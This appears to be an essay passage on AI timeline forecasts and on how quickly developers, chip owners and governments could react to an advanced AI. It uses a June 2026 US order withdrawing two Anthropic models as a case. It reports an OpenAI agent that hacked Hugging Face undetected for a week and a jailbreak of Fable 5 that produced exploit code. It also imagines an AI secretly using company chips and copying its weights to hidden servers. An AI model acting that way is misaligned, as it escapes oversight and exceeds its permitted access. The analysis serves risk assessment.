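*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo (2026), forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened on that schedule, the second would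 follow the first by less than a year.

They tried several methods, including these:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much people say AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
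| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 (median) |

METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They warn that people may overestimate their own gains from AI, and say they wrote quickly and may have made mistakes. The methods share much of their evidence, a lot of it from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the group's most aggressive model three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. That is a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but also a reason to trust the model less. The group hasn't settled why the model was wrong.

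Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil says the main disagreement is about the likelihood of a software-only intelligence explosion, which would use no new chips and little new real-world data, and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence justifies more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent, and expects current weaknesses, such as the large amounts of data that models need, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

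Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace, far above the 1.7 times that METR's figures imply. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, and a year of faster progress at one company can't show that it will. However, Erdil has also moved towards shorter timelines. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he previously expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. The deciding question then was whether acting as an independent agent is much harder for AI than specialised skill.

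Neither man's view fully supports the resource-acquisition argument. If Kokotajlo is right, most of the early gains come from software on chips that developers already have, so the AI wouldn't need to acquire much. If Erdil is right, further progress probably needs more compute and new data, and the AI would face the waiting times in the table. The argument works best if the truth is between these positions, with software gains that are large but stall unless the AI gets a few times more chips.

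### Who could act in time

People need time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it, so only automatic limits, such as a cap on how many chips one program can use, are quick enough to work within minutes. Within hours, the developer's staff can stop a program and the owners of its chips can cut off the power, if they know which machines to stop.

Governments can act within days if the law already gives them the power. Rival developers may need weeks or months to match a new model, though they can examine it sooner and report what they find. They also have a reason to speed up their own work, which could make the problem worse. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would take longer still because competitors and then countries would have to agree. New laws and treaties could affect the construction of factories and robots,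 but would probably come too late to affect a software advance that took three months.

Noticing the problem may be the slowest part of responding to it. An OpenAI agent that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report described by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. If an agent secretly controlled 1 percent of OpenAI's chips, or 17,000 H100e, it could run about 250,000 digital workers by Epoch AI's median conversion. In a week, they would do nearly 5,000 years of human work, though only on tasks that AI can already do.

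### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could act against a model it knew about. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

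On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

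The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost access at different times, but within an evening Anthropic had clearly begun to withdraw a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

Restoring access took much longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

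Speed did not guarantee a good decision. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also says that government researchers who tested the safeguards found them extremely strong. In its first statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models in early August but did not publish it.

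The order worked quickly because the circumstances were favourable. Amazon's researchers had already found the problem, the government knew which company to contact, Anthropic complied despite its objections, and the models weren't trying to stay online. The order only stopped people from using the models, so it didn't test whether anyone could shut down every running copy.

The first stage would be much harder if the AI hid, because perhaps nobody would know there was anything to report. If it had already copied its weights to servers rented under other names, cutting off all of Anthropic's customers would not have affected those copies. Investigators would have to find each server and persuade or compel its owner to turn it off, and the AI could make more copies in the meantime.
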